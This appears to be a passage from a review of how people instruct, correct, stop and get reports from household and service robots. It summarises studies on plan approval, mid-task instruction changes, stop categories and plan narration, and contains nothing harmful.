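Air traffic control has a formal version of acceptance, called read-back. The pilot repeats an instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. This catches a misheard altitude, but a robot that repeats "clear the table" has shown only that it heard the words. A more useful read-back gives the robot's interpretation: "I'll take six plates and the glass to the kitchen, and leave the vase and the newspaper." The owner can then correct the robot if the vase should go too.

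*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a robot that reads back a whole plan. The robot derives the plan from a video of a person doing the task and turns the plan's numbers into words. The final position of a cup on a plate, for example, might become "plate center, touching, turning 90°". The user then asks for changes by speaking. If the user says that the cup is full, the language model may slow the movement to avoid spills. The user can also go back to the previous version, and the robot moves only after the user sends the final plan.

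A description in words can leave out details that matter. Merlo and colleagues' software rounds each rotation to the nearest 45 degrees, so it would describe a 20-degree turn of a cup as 0°. If the user doesn't edit that step, the robot uses the original numbers, so they could approve "0°" for a full cup and then see it tilt by 20 degrees.

When a robot can't interpret an instruction, it has to ask, and the best question depends on what went wrong. In a series of US Army Research Laboratory studies, a participant acting as commander spoke to a remote robot, while hidden experimenters played the part of its language software. They accepted an instruction only if it contained a clear action and a clear endpoint. "Move forward" lacks an endpoint, so the experimenters replied that the commander could give a distance or name an object. Matthew Marge and Alexander Rudnicky asked people online to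 write a robot's replies to instructions that could refer to several objects or that the robot could not carry out. People tended to answer ambiguous instructions with a specific question, such as which of two boxes the speaker meant, and impossible ones by offering an alternative. These replies show what people consider helpful, which may differ from what works when a robot is waiting to move.

The speaker may also be wrong about the building. Cui Jian, Hui Shi and colleagues at the University of Bremen studied route instructions for Rolland, the wheelchair that Bredereke and Lankenau analysed. They call a mismatch between the speaker's mental picture of a place and the robot's map "conceptual mode confusion". For example, someone might tell the wheelchair to pass the lift and turn left into the kitchen when the kitchen is on the right. If the wheelchair follows the instruction literally,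 it will take the user into another room. The Bremen software represented each step as a simple spatial relation, such as "left of" or "past", and tested the steps against the map before the wheelchair moved. When a step failed, the software could report it and suggest a correction. This works only if the map is right, so the robot should present the correction as a question.

### Knowing when to ask

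Instructing a robot is hardly worthwhile if it asks about everything. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a language-model planner should ask for help. The planner lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. These probabilities are often badly calibrated, so the designers first test the planner on practice instructions for which they know the right action.

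Suppose there are 99 practice instructions and the designers want the right action to be among the robot's candidates at least 90% of the time. For each instruction, they calculate an error score, which is one minus the probability the planner gave to the right action. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.85, the robot will keep every action with a probability of at least 0.15. When the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the planner might give 0.55 to a plastic bowl and 0.40 to a metal one. Both are above 0.15, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the planner gave the plastic bowl 0.90 and the metal one 0.06, the robot would use the plastic bowl without asking, because it would be the only candidate left.

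The 90% figure is an average over instructions like the practice ones, so it does not mean that each separate choice is 90% safe. It may not hold in a household whose objects and habits differ from those in the practice set. It also covers only the choice of action, so the robot may still pick the right bowl and drop it.

### Plays with agreed names

Another approach is to settle the meaning of an instruction in advance. Christopher Miller and colleagues' Playbook borrows the idea from team sports, where a captain calls a play by name and everyone knows their part. The operator and the software share a library of tasks, each divided into subtasks. An operator can call a whole play, or set some of the details and let a planner supply the rest. If the planner cannot meet all the operator's demands, it reports this before anything moves. For the dining room, a play called "dishes only" could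 specify that vases stay, that the robot empties glasses before carrying them, and that it gives up after two minutes at a locked door.

Raja Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which each participant supervised up to eight robots. Participants did better when they could use both automated plays and manual control, though their workload rose slightly. In another experiment, participants did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when supervising four robots, but not when supervising eight. These results support giving operators a choice of how much to specify. The experiments did not test whether a named play prevents misunderstandings, and an instruction like "dishes only" is no more helpful than "clear the table" to a householder who has forgotten what it includes.

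### From "what" to "why" in the Atacama

The strongest field evidence about misunderstood plans comes from a project in which scientists in Pittsburgh used a rover called Zoë to look for life in Chile's Atacama Desert. They sent plans to engineers in the desert, who commanded the rover and sent back its data. Stubbs and her colleagues observed the two teams for more than 800 hours in 2004 and 2005. They recorded 57 problems caused by a lack of common ground in the first year and 91 in the second, more than half of all the errors and miscommunications they found. The second season was longer, so the rate was roughly four a day in both years, even though the rover had become more autonomous.

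The scientists' problems changed as Zoë gained autonomy. When it had little, they mostly lacked information about what it had done and in what conditions. One image seemed to show half the ground glowing, a possible sign of life, and the team spent nearly a day working out that the cause was sunlight. For part of the 2005 season, Zoë could decide whether a promising image deserved a fuller set of measurements. The scientists could see that it often took no further measurements, but not why, and they discussed this on five days. The engineers knew that wet rocks and stray sunlight sometimes interfered, but this did not reach the scientists in Pittsburgh. Problems understanding why the rover did what it did generally took more days to resolve than problems of missing context.

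Greater autonomy may not explain the whole shift. In 2005 the engineers also began sending a daily report of what the rover had and had not done, which probably removed some of the earlier confusion. The report did not explain the rover's decisions.

The scientists' instructions also came without reasons. An engineer following one plan said, "For some reason, they want another [panorama], so that's what I'll do now." Zoë likewise received a list of actions without their scientific purpose, so it had no basis for choosing a useful substitute when something went wrong.

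Stubbs's remedy was a robot proxy, a program on the user's side that models the robot and records the user's goals. It checks a plan before the user sends it and can warn, for example, that two planned images will not overlap. In a simulated search for life on rocks, people with the proxy worked more efficiently, collected better data and knew more about the robot's state than people without it.

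### Viewing and editing a plan before the robot moves

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a visible plan helps when the robot is in the same room as the user. The system uses the language model GPT 5.1 to turn a typed instruction into a plan for two robot arms at a table. The user can run the plan in a physics simulation before sending it to the real arms. The simulation shows, for instance, whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin lands inside.

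Thirty-five people each did one of three tasks: setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing cups and a bowl into a box. Each person did the task three times, in varying order, with different versions of the interface:

- **No-Plan** hid the plan. Users could change it only by rewording their instruction.
- **Plan-Only** listed the main actions, with the arm and object for each.
- **Plan+Edit** also showed the smaller steps inside each action, let users step through them in simulation, and let them reorder actions or change positions.

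The difference in detail was large. One participant's plan for clearing the table had a starting position and three pick-and-place actions, which contained 26 smaller steps. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 3.15 with No-Plan, 3.50 with Plan+Edit (p = 0.007) |
| Transparency of the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 with No-Plan, 4.77 with Plan+Edit (p = 0.026) |
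| Task load (higher is harder) | 29.9 with Plan-Only, 37.9 with Plan+Edit (p = 0.002) |
| Usability | No significant difference, and below average for all three |
| Task success (0 to 3 subtasks) | No significant difference |
| Plan revisions per trial | 3.7 with No-Plan, 3.8 with Plan-Only, 6.9 with Plan+Edit |
| Simulation runs per trial | 4.7 with No-Plan, 4.3 with Plan-Only, 7.6 with Plan+Edit |

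Plan-Only, which showed the list of main actions, did not significantly improve control or transparency over No-Plan. Plan+Edit brought small gains over No-Plan on both measures but was not significantly better than Plan-Only on either. The transparency gain is fragile because it would not be significant under a strict correction for comparing three interfaces, which would lower the p threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Schroder and colleagues mention no such correction. They timed the trials but report no time saved.

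All three versions included the simulation, which may be why people felt more in control without achieving more. Even with No-Plan, users could watch what the arms would do, and did so between four and five times per trial. The experiment therefore measured what a written plan adds to a preview. Stubbs's participants without a proxy had less information before they sent a plan, which may explain why her checking software improved results.

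Nineteen participants said that seeing the steps in Plan+Edit made the plan clearer, and one used the steps to find where the software had misinterpreted an instruction. Others never used the editing tools. Some who were struggling to place an object kept rewording the instruction, although typing in a position would have been quicker. The extra task load was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task, where one participant thought editing was unnecessary because the positions were already right. A home robot might therefore show a short plan for routine jobs and offer the details for unusual ones.

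Six participants complained that similar instructions produced different plans. An owner who approved yesterday's plan for "clear the table" has therefore not approved today's.

### Plans that change or go unread after approval

An approved plan can be out of date before the robot starts. SHRIMP needed up to a minute and a half to generate a plan, and participants had ten minutes to revise it. Its plans contain the coordinates at which the arms will grasp each object, so if a child moves a cup after the owner approves the plan, an arm that does not check the cup's position again will miss it. In trials by Gomez and colleagues, the robot that tracked only its current action failed 28% of the time when the second book was not where the plan assumed. Nobody had approved those plans, but approval would not have corrected the wrong assumption about the book's position.

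The robot can store the assumptions behind a plan along with the approval and check them again just before it moves. If a cup has only shifted a few centimetres, the robot can adjust its reach. If the cup is now full, the robot should ask for approval again. Changes that happen once the robot is moving need other methods, because stopping halfway has its own consequences.

People may also approve a plan without reading it. The SHRIMP study did not test this, and its participants had good reason to read the plan because an experimenter had asked them to get the task right. In a study outside robotics, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms of service required them to give up their first-born child. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed the clause.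 A robot's plan is much shorter and concerns objects the owner can see, so she may read it more carefully, at least for the first few weeks. Researchers could test this by putting an error in an occasional plan and counting how many people catch it.

For now, pressing "approve" is weak evidence that the owner knows what the robot will do. Her answer to a question about the one doubtful choice, such as "Does the vase stay on the table?", is better evidence, because she has to think about the vase to answer.

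## Changing the instruction while the robot is acting

An owner can change her mind after approving a plan. Suppose the robot is reaching for a plate when she says, "Take the glass, not the plate." The robot now has two instructions and has already started to act on the first. She needs to know what it will do about each of them, and when.

### What can happen to the second instruction

The simplest rule is that the new instruction replaces the old one. *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small wheeled robot with an arm that works this way. Its planner, the language model GPT-5.2, uses the latest instruction, the camera image and the whole conversation so far to write a new list of actions, which replaces whatever remained of the previous list. The planner can also rewrite the list when the scene changes, so a plan the user is relying on may disappear even though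 nobody has said anything.

Other robots keep a list of tasks and edit it. Pashangpour and colleagues describe an earlier service robot, CoBot, which a person could stop and ask what it was doing. The person could also cancel the current task, insert a new one to do at once, or schedule one for afterwards. Only asking should leave the plan unchanged, so the software has to distinguish "Are you taking the glass?" from an order to take it.

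In *Task-Aware Positioning for Improvisational Tasks in Mobile Construction Robots*, Jang, Baek and Lee (2026) use a language model to edit the task list of a four-legged robot for building sites. The model can reorder, remove, add or reword tasks, or put an urgent one first. If an edit affects the current task, the software first sends a stop signal to the modules that move the robot, then issues the new version. Stopping is fairly easy when the robot's job is to walk somewhere, because it leaves nothing half done, but it is harder when the robot is holding something, such as a plate.

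A home robot can also merge the two instructions. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, describe software that chooses between four responses:

- **Fuse.** "Switch off the bedside lamp too while you're in there" becomes an extra step in the robot's current visit to the bedroom.
- **Queue.** "Turn on the exhaust fan in the bathroom too" waits until later, because the current job doesn't take the robot to the bathroom.
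- **Preempt.** "The bathtub is overflowing - turn off the tap now!" goes ahead of everything else.
- **Clarify.** "Bring me my mug" leads to a question, because the robot doesn't know where to look.

To fuse a new step, CIRRA divides the existing plan into visits, each beginning with a walk to some place. It finds the first visit to the right place, and a language model checks whether the new step conflicts with anything the robot will do there. If it does, CIRRA tries a later visit. Otherwise, the language model scores every position for the new step within the visit, and CIRRA uses the highest-scoring one. All the existing steps stay in their original order.

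Keeping the old steps matters when the owner is counting on them. Zhang and colleagues used 120 written household scenes to compare CIRRA with systems in which a language model rewrites the remaining plan. One of those systems dropped or reordered unfinished steps in 84 scenes. CIRRA only inserts steps, so it can't drop or reorder existing ones. It chose the right response in 74.2% of scenes, compared with 44.2% for the best plan-rewriting system. Most of its errors came from misinterpreting the request, and with a larger language model it scored 91.6%.

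The test's designers defined "right" using the same rules that CIRRA follows, so the scores are weak evidence of what householders would want. For example, "The kitchen recycling goes out too" is ambiguous under those rules because "out" is not the name of a room. Many owners would find it annoying to be asked what they meant.

A robot must sometimes also refuse an instruction, perhaps because the object is too heavy or the owner has told it to stay out of the room. If it refuses silently, the owner will see it carry on with the plate, just as she would if it had queued her request or merged it into a later visit.

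### Subtasks that the robot should finish first

CIRRA also determines when a new instruction may interrupt the current subtask. Every skill has one of three labels. The robot can leave an "immediate" skill at any time and a "safe point" skill only at certain moments, and it must complete an "uninterruptible" one. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a Unitree G1 humanoid working at two tables. The table in this section lists some of the robot's skills.

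| Skill | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a table | Immediate | The robot can stop walking at any time |
| Putting a block into a basket | Immediate | Halting does no harm |
| Swapping the items on two plates | Safe point | Each item is secure once it is on a plate |
| Putting a block into a drawer | Safe point | The robot can stop after opening, placing or closing |
| Inserting a ball into a hand-held can | Uninterruptible | Letting go would drop the can or the ball |
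| Hanging a roll of tape on a rack | Uninterruptible | The tape is lined up with the peg |

In 125 trials, CIRRA always interrupted at the moment the label allowed, while the comparison systems did so at most 51.6% of the time on average. Those systems didn't use the labels, so the result shows that CIRRA follows its labels but not that the labels are right. Each label is attached to a skill, not to an object, so a robot would treat carrying an empty glass and carrying a full one the same way unless someone had defined a separate skill for each.

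The labels applied even when the new instruction was supposed to take priority. So if an owner shouts that the bath is overflowing while the robot is hanging up a roll of tape, the robot will keep hanging up the tape. Without an explanation, she may reasonably think it didn't hear her, and repeat herself or grab its arm. If the robot gave a short reply such as "after I've hung this up", she would know that it had received the instruction and what it was waiting for.

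### Heard, accepted, begun and effective

If the robot replies only "OK", the owner can't tell how far her instruction has got. It passes through four stages.

1. The instruction is **heard** when the speech software has turned it into the right words.
2. It is **accepted** when the planner has changed the task queue to include it.
3. It has **begun** when the lower layer, such as a VLA, has received the new subtask.
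4. It is **effective** when the robot's movements serve the new instruction and no longer serve the old one.

An instruction can fail to pass between any two of these. A planner may receive the words correctly and still not change its decision. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) tested four language models on instructions about scenes recorded with a real robot, each with a fixed list of possible actions. Some rewordings left the task the same, and others changed what the robot should do. All four models were better at keeping a correct decision than at changing it when the task changed. Three were small, with about 7 billion parameters, so a larger planner may do better.

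CIRRA's labels deliberately delay the step from accepted to begun, and an interface can display this delay because the planner tracks it. The step from begun to effective is harder to observe. When a VLA receives a new subtask, the task queue and the screen can show it as under way regardless of what the arm is doing.

### What happens when the policy gets a new instruction

*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) measured how often VLAs act on such a change. It tested 13 VLA configurations in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Each trial began with one instruction. At an early, middle or late stage, such as approaching the object, lifting it or carrying it, the software replaced that instruction with a second one and left the scene unchanged. It also discarded any movements the VLA had already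 computed, so leftover movements could not explain a failure. The robot then had 300 actions to reach the new goal. The benchmark used 40 revised instructions of seven types and tested each instruction from 50 starting arrangements.

The 13 VLAs succeeded on average 95.8% of the time on the original object tasks, but only 1.6% of the time when the instruction changed which object to move. Five never succeeded with the changed instruction. The best, DM0.5, succeeded 13.5% of the time, and without it the average would be under 1%.

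The table gives averages over the 13 configurations, calculated from the scores that Jiang and colleagues list for each. A trial counts as a success only if the goal is still met at the end. The examples are adapted to the dining room.

| What changes | Example | Original task | Revised mid-task | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | "To the sink, not the dishwasher" | 89.0% | 51.8% | 68.8% |
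| Several requirements at once | "The glass to the sink", instead of "the plate to the dishwasher" | 85.7% | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| Object | "The glass, not the plate" | 95.8% | 1.6% | 13.5% |
| Final state | "Leave the drawer open", instead of "shut it" | 72.1% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Placement | "Beside the bowl, not in it" | 53.6% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| One object out of several | "The plate and the glass", instead of "the plate and the cup" | 85.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
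| Which of two similar objects | "The plate by the vase, not the one by the newspaper" | 92.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Some of the gap could arise because the revised tasks are harder than the original ones. To check this, Jiang and colleagues also gave each revised instruction at the start of a trial. The VLAs often did far better than when the instruction changed mid-task. For one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, the difference on changes to several requirements was 96.7 percentage points, so it could do the new tasks but hardly ever when it had to switch to them halfway through the old ones.

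Changing the destination worked much better than changing the object, probably because a robot already holding the right plate only has to take it somewhere else. A smaller test in a single scene supports this. The VLAs π0 and π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with a changed destination, even after grasping the object. When the instruction changed to a different object after the grasp, neither succeeded in any of five trials, although both could do the task when given that instruction from the start. When the object was changed before the grasp, π0.5 succeeded in three of five trials and π0 in none.

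### Finishing the old task first

When a VLA reached the new goal after a change of object, it had usually completed the old task first. DM0.5 did so in 184 of its 192 successes and MolmoAct2 in 59 of its 65. In one task, the instruction changed from placing a tin of soup to placing some cream cheese. DM0.5 had placed the cheese in 4 of 15 trials after 300 actions and in all 15 after 600, but each time it placed the soup first. The benchmark counts these trials as successes, although an owner who had said "the cheese, not the soup" would have seen the robot place the soup before the cheese.

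A robot can also meet the new goal by accident. Jiang and colleagues restored 94 simulated scenes to the moment of the change and ran each twice, once with the old instruction and once with the new. They counted the new goal as reached if it held for ten observations in a row. The robot reached the new goal under both instructions in 37 scenes, under neither in 54, and only under the new instruction in three. The 37 all involved a final state, such as a drawer that should stay open. A robot that is about to close an open drawer meets that goal briefly, and an owner who glanced at the drawer then would think that the robot had understood. On changes involving a final state, DM0.5 scored 64.9% by the ten-observation measure but 0.2% when the goal was checked at the end of the trial.

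Continuing with part of the old task can be correct. In one trial, the instruction changed from putting cream cheese and butter in a basket to putting cream cheese and soup in it. DM0.5 left the cheese where it was, added the soup and ignored the butter. So the owner can't tell whether the change has taken effect just by checking whether the robot is still handling something from the first instruction.

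### Why the arm's position matters

The VLAs' choice of object depended heavily on where the arm already was. Jiang and colleagues ran 160 trials with π0.5 and DM0.5, varying the instruction, the arm's posture and the positions of two objects. When the arm started from the posture it had reached in the first task, both VLAs touched the nearer object first every time, whichever object the instruction named. When it started from a neutral posture, DM0.5 touched the named object first in all 40 trials and π0.5 in 29 of 40.

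So the VLAs could use the words, but an arm already stretched towards the plate was a stronger cue. This fits their usual training data, which consists of demonstrations that start from a standard position and go straight to one goal. In such data, an arm close to a plate is nearly always about to pick it up.

It also suggests that moving the arm back before giving the new instruction could help. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a simple script. When the robot hadn't yet grasped anything, the script raised π0.5's successes from 0 to 20 out of 50 trials, and DM0.5's from 4 to 25. When the robot was already holding the wrong object, moving the arm back didn't help unless the script opened the gripper first. With both steps, π0.5 rose from 1 to 19 out of 50 and DM0.5 from 4 to 24.

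But in 49 of every 50 trials in which the script opened the gripper, the object dropped. That may not matter with a block, but it does with a plate. When only the destination had changed after a grasp, the script also reduced π0.5's successes from 19 to 16 out of 25, because the robot released an object it still needed. Before using the script, a robot would therefore have to identify what kind of change the owner had made, and it would need somewhere to put the plate down.

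### Undoing before redoing

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective way of moving back. A language model with a view of the robot monitors a faster policy and rewrites its instruction when necessary. The robot then retraces the arm's path by carrying out its past movement commands in reverse order and in the opposite direction, before starting on the new instruction. The method needs no extra training because it uses only the robot's record of its commands.

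They tested it in simulation with two policies that predict how the scene will develop as well as how to move. In some trials, the user corrected the instruction after three chunks of movement. In others, the robot started with a misheard instruction, and only the language model had the one the user intended.

| Situation | Fast-WAM alone | Fast-WAM with RoboThink | Cosmos Policy alone | Cosmos Policy with RoboThink |
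|---|---|---|---|---|
| User changes the task | 7% | 91% | 20% | 100% |
| User changes the object | 71% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Robot misheard the task | 0% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Robot misheard the object | 53% | 98% | 44% | 98% |

In the last row, the policies working alone fetched the object the user wanted 53% and 44% of the time, even though they were only ever told to fetch a different one. They probably recognised the scene and did the task they had practised in it, regardless of the instruction. This may also have inflated the scores for a changed object, which would help explain why they are so much higher than those in DTU-Bench. The changes also came early, after about 30 actions, when the robot had less to undo.

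Timing made a large difference. When the robot went back only after the language model flagged that the robot was doing the wrong task, Fast-WAM's success with misheard tasks was 56%, because by then it was often too late. Going back every time the language model rewrote an instruction was no better as a general rule, since some rewrites only restated the user's request more plainly and the robot was already doing the right thing. The language model also takes about eight seconds to respond, and the robot stands still while it waits.

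RoboThink's "undo" moves the arm back but doesn't reverse what the robot has done to the room, so spilled water stays spilled. RoboThink also opens the gripper as the arm returns, so a robot that was already carrying a plate would let go of it at the start. An older system for handling spoken corrections, described by Pashangpour and colleagues, could plan undo steps when a correction called for them. In the dining room, such a step would be putting the plate back on the table, which takes longer but leaves the plate intact.

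Developers can also train a policy to switch tasks. According to Jiang and colleagues, SwitchVLA trains a policy that accounts for what the robot is touching, and ReSteer generates extra training data to make policies easier to redirect. Neither was among the 13 configurations in DTU-Bench, so the benchmark's results don't show how much such training helps.

### A change that the robot has acknowledged but not made

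Given the layers of an instructed robot, these results suggest a new kind of mode confusion. For example, the owner says, "The glass, not the plate." The planner replaces "pick up the plate" with "pick up the glass" in the task queue and has the robot answer, "OK, the glass." The screen shows the same change. The VLA receives the new subtask, but the arm is already close to the plate, so the robot picks up the plate. The reply and the screen correctly report the planner's decision but mislead the owner about what the robot is doing.

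Nobody has shown that this happens to real owners. DTU-Bench and RoboThink ran in simulation, without anyone supervising the robot, and DTU-Bench tested policies without a planner above them. ExpressMM has a language model as a planner above a π0.5 policy, and in DTU-Bench a version of π0.5 trained for LIBERO succeeded in only 0.7% of trials with a changed object. ExpressMM might not fail as often, because its training and tasks are different and its planner can order the robot to move back as a separate step. Pashangpour and colleagues report that another layered system, Hi Robot, followed mid-task corrections better than a single VLA did.

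The amount of confusion would also depend on how long the gap lasts. An owner standing beside the robot would see within seconds that it had picked up the plate, but one who had called out from another room and heard "OK" would have no reason to check. An owner who saw the robot with the plate might also assume that it had misheard her and repeat the instruction. The planner would then change nothing, because its queue would already show the glass.

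A robot could wait to confirm a new instruction until the instruction changes its movement. It might first answer "I heard: the glass," and say "I'm getting the glass now" only when the gripper has turned away from the plate. Software could check for the change by running the VLA twice on the same camera picture, once with each instruction, and comparing the movements. If they are nearly the same, the new instruction is not yet affecting the arm. The test would give some false warnings, because two tasks can begin with the same movement, and it would roughly double the computing needed while it ran.

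### Stop, pause and cancel

Telling a VLA to "stop" through the language layer is another change of instruction, and the DTU-Bench evidence is a good reason not to rely on it. A stop should go straight to the safety layer, which can halt the motors whatever the VLA computes.

Owners also use "stop" for several different requests, which have different effects on the robot and its task.

| Command | Movement | Task | What should happen to a held plate |
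|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends as soon as possible | Undecided until someone says more | The robot keeps hold of it if it can |
| Pause | Ends, at once or at a safe point | Stays in the queue | The robot keeps hold of it or puts it down |
| Cancel | May continue for a while | Leaves the queue | The robot has to put it somewhere |

Cancelling an instruction changes the robot's commitment. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, it removes the reason for a persistent goal. The robot may still have to move, for example to put down a plate it was clearing from the table. An owner who says "cancel" because a child has run in front of the robot may therefore find that it keeps moving. If she says "stop" to call off the job, the robot may halt and later start again. The safest response to an unclear "stop" would be to hold still and then ask whether to carry on.

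Engineers divide stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- A **category 0** stop cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- A **category 1** stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- A **category 2** stop brings it to rest under control and leaves the power on.

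An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. That makes sense for a saw, which is safest without power, but a robot holding something can be more dangerous without it. A suction gripper will soon drop the plate once its pump stops, but a gripper held closed by a spring will keep hold of it. The arm may sag unless it has brakes, and a two-legged robot may fall over. A category 2 stop lets the robot hold the plate and keep its balance, but its motors can still move it if the control software fails.

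The categories also suggest that an "uninterruptible" skill could still allow some stops. The G1's ball-and-can skill has that label because letting go would drop something. A category 2 stop in which both hands keep their grip could be safe in the middle of the skill, but switching to another task would not be. If a designer uses the label to block both stopping and switching tasks, the robot may not hold still when someone asks it to. CIRRA's paused skills go into standby and later continue from what the camera shows at that point, so the owner also needs to know whether a motionless robot will resume.

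### The dancing robot in Cupertino

A good stop command is of little use if nobody can reach it. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) describes a video of a humanoid robot dancing wildly and knocking things off a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in California while employees try to restrain it. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot kept going for about another minute. The reports appeared in March 2026, though Ngo's *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (2026) puts the incident a few weeks earlier.

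ABC7 and Ngo both cite a report in the Mercury News, a local newspaper, that someone had accidentally chosen a more energetic dance. Haidilao said staff had moved the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, so it had too little room. Both accounts can be true, and in both the robot was carrying out its last command. Accidentally choosing the wrong dance is a slip and not in itself mode confusion, although colleagues who expected the gentle dance would have been briefly mistaken about what the robot would do.

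The staff struggled to end the dance. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs describes one employee trying to hold the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its app. Two colleagues came to help. If the app was the quickest way to stop the robot, she had to find the right screen with one hand while holding the robot with the other.

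Jacobs quotes an online commenter who asked why the robot didn't have a big red button on its back. A button would have been faster than an app, but it would need to trigger the right kind of stop. If it just cut the power, a humanoid in the middle of a dance could fall onto the table and the people eating there.

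## Reporting state and plans in text, speech and on screens

Everyone in the Cupertino restaurant could see that the robot was dancing, but an owner who has gone upstairs can't see her robot and has to rely on what it reports. Even a short job involves far more movements and decisions than she could follow, so the software has to select a few facts and put them into words. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

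### One route in different words

When Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso wrote *Verbalization* in 2016, they knew of no robot that narrated its plans and experiences in plain English. They developed a method for CoBot, which escorted visitors and carried objects around Carnegie Mellon University. People there wanted to know different things about it. A researcher might want every detail of a journey, while an office worker might only ask why the robot was late. The method therefore has three settings:

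- **Abstraction** controls the vocabulary. The robot can use map coordinates, distances and times, left and right turns, or the names of rooms and corridors.
- **Locality** controls which part of the journey the robot describes. This can be the whole route, one building or floor, or the area around a single landmark.
- **Specificity** controls the amount of detail. A "general picture" covers the journey in one sentence, a "summary" has a sentence for each floor, and a "detailed narrative" describes every stretch.

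Suppose a home robot carries a glass from the dining room along the hallway, past the stairs and into the kitchen. If the method is set to name places and describe the whole route in full detail, it would produce something like "I started from the dining room, then I went through the hallway, then I passed the stairs, then I reached the kitchen." If it is set to give distances and summarise only the hallway, it would produce something like "I travelled 7 metres in 25 seconds in the hallway."

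The software produces both in the same way. It labels the points on the route, discards those outside the chosen area and divides the rest into segments. It fills in a template sentence for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

Rosenthal and colleagues tried all 36 combinations of the settings (4 × 3 × 3) on 24 routes. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and general pictures averaged 10 to 18. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a detailed narrative would take 22 to 42 seconds and a general picture 4 to 7. A robot that described its work aloud in full detail would often still be describing one subtask while it did the next. The test confirmed that the settings change the text, but it involved no listeners, so it didn't test whether anyone understood the robot better.

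The method also needed a hand-labelled map, which Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, considered impractical for large or unfamiliar buildings. He trained an image classifier to recognise which floor CoBot had reached when it left a lift, and it made no mistakes on the test images. Selvaraj also distinguished describing an action from explaining it. A robot that names the street it took describes its route, but it explains the route only if it adds that this was the shortest way. The three settings change only the description, so an owner could hear about every room the robot passed through and still not know why it took the glass first.

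Later systems narrated more than journeys. In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues applied narration to a humanoid doing kitchen tasks. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) describes RONAR, in which a large language model writes the narration from the robot's sensor data and other records. Its alert, info and debug modes give different amounts of detail, and it avoids repeating what it has already reported. In tests, its narrations helped people get a robot working again more efficiently after a failure.

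### Scoring what the listener would learn

A setting such as "detailed narrative" suits a type of listener but does not adjust to what a particular listener already knows. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) propose that the robot choose the statements that would teach its listener the most.

Their robot keeps two models. One contains its own plan, π, and its beliefs and goal, b. The other is its estimate of what the user thinks these are. The mismatch between the two is:

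H = −log P_user(π, b)

Here P_user(π, b) is the probability that the user, by the robot's estimate, gives to the robot's actual plan, beliefs and goal. H is zero when the user is certain and right. The score of a statement o, called its information gain, is the amount by which it reduces this mismatch:

IG(o) = log P_user(π, b | o) − log P_user(π, b)

For example, a visitor meets the robot in the hallway and thinks it equally likely to be clearing the table, laying it, watering the flowers or fetching the newspaper. The robot is clearing the table. The visitor has no other doubts, and after each statement, all plans that contain the stated action remain equally likely to the visitor. The scores use base-2 logarithms, so they are in bits.

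| Statement | Plans that include it | Probability of the true plan afterwards | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll go to the dining room." | All four | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| "I'll pick up a plate." | Clearing and laying | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "I'll put a plate in the dishwasher." | Clearing only | 1 | 2 bits |

An action that isn't in the robot's plan scores minus infinity, so the robot never announces it. Its statements are therefore consistent with the stored plan, though it may still fail to carry out that plan.

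The software chooses a set of several statements by scoring every combination of that size. Choosing 3 actions from a 10-step plan means scoring 120 combinations, but choosing 5 from a 30-step plan means scoring 142,506. A robot with long plans would need a quicker search.

Persiani and Hellström compared this informative order with two simpler ones. "Increasing" order starts with the first action in the plan, and "decreasing" order starts with the last. The table shows the opening statements for one ten-step plan from their user study, in which a robot collects two objects from a warehouse and leaves.

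| Order | Opening statement | Next | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Go to the central corridor | Reach the warehouse doors | Enter the blue warehouse |
| Decreasing | Leave by the bottom door | Go to the right corridor | Reach the warehouse doors |
| Informative | Grab a red circle | Grab a blue cube | Leave by the bottom door |

Ten people each worked through 12 scenarios on a screen. They saw the layout, the objects and the robot's position, and received its plan one statement at a time. After each statement, they chose the robot's goal from three possibilities or said they didn't know. The plans averaged about nine actions.

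With the informative order, people identified the goal 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two statements. They needed half the plan to do as well with the decreasing order, and nearly all of it with the increasing order. People reached the right answer significantly earlier with the informative order than with the increasing order (p = 0.0014) and, less certainly, than with the decreasing order (p = 0.04).

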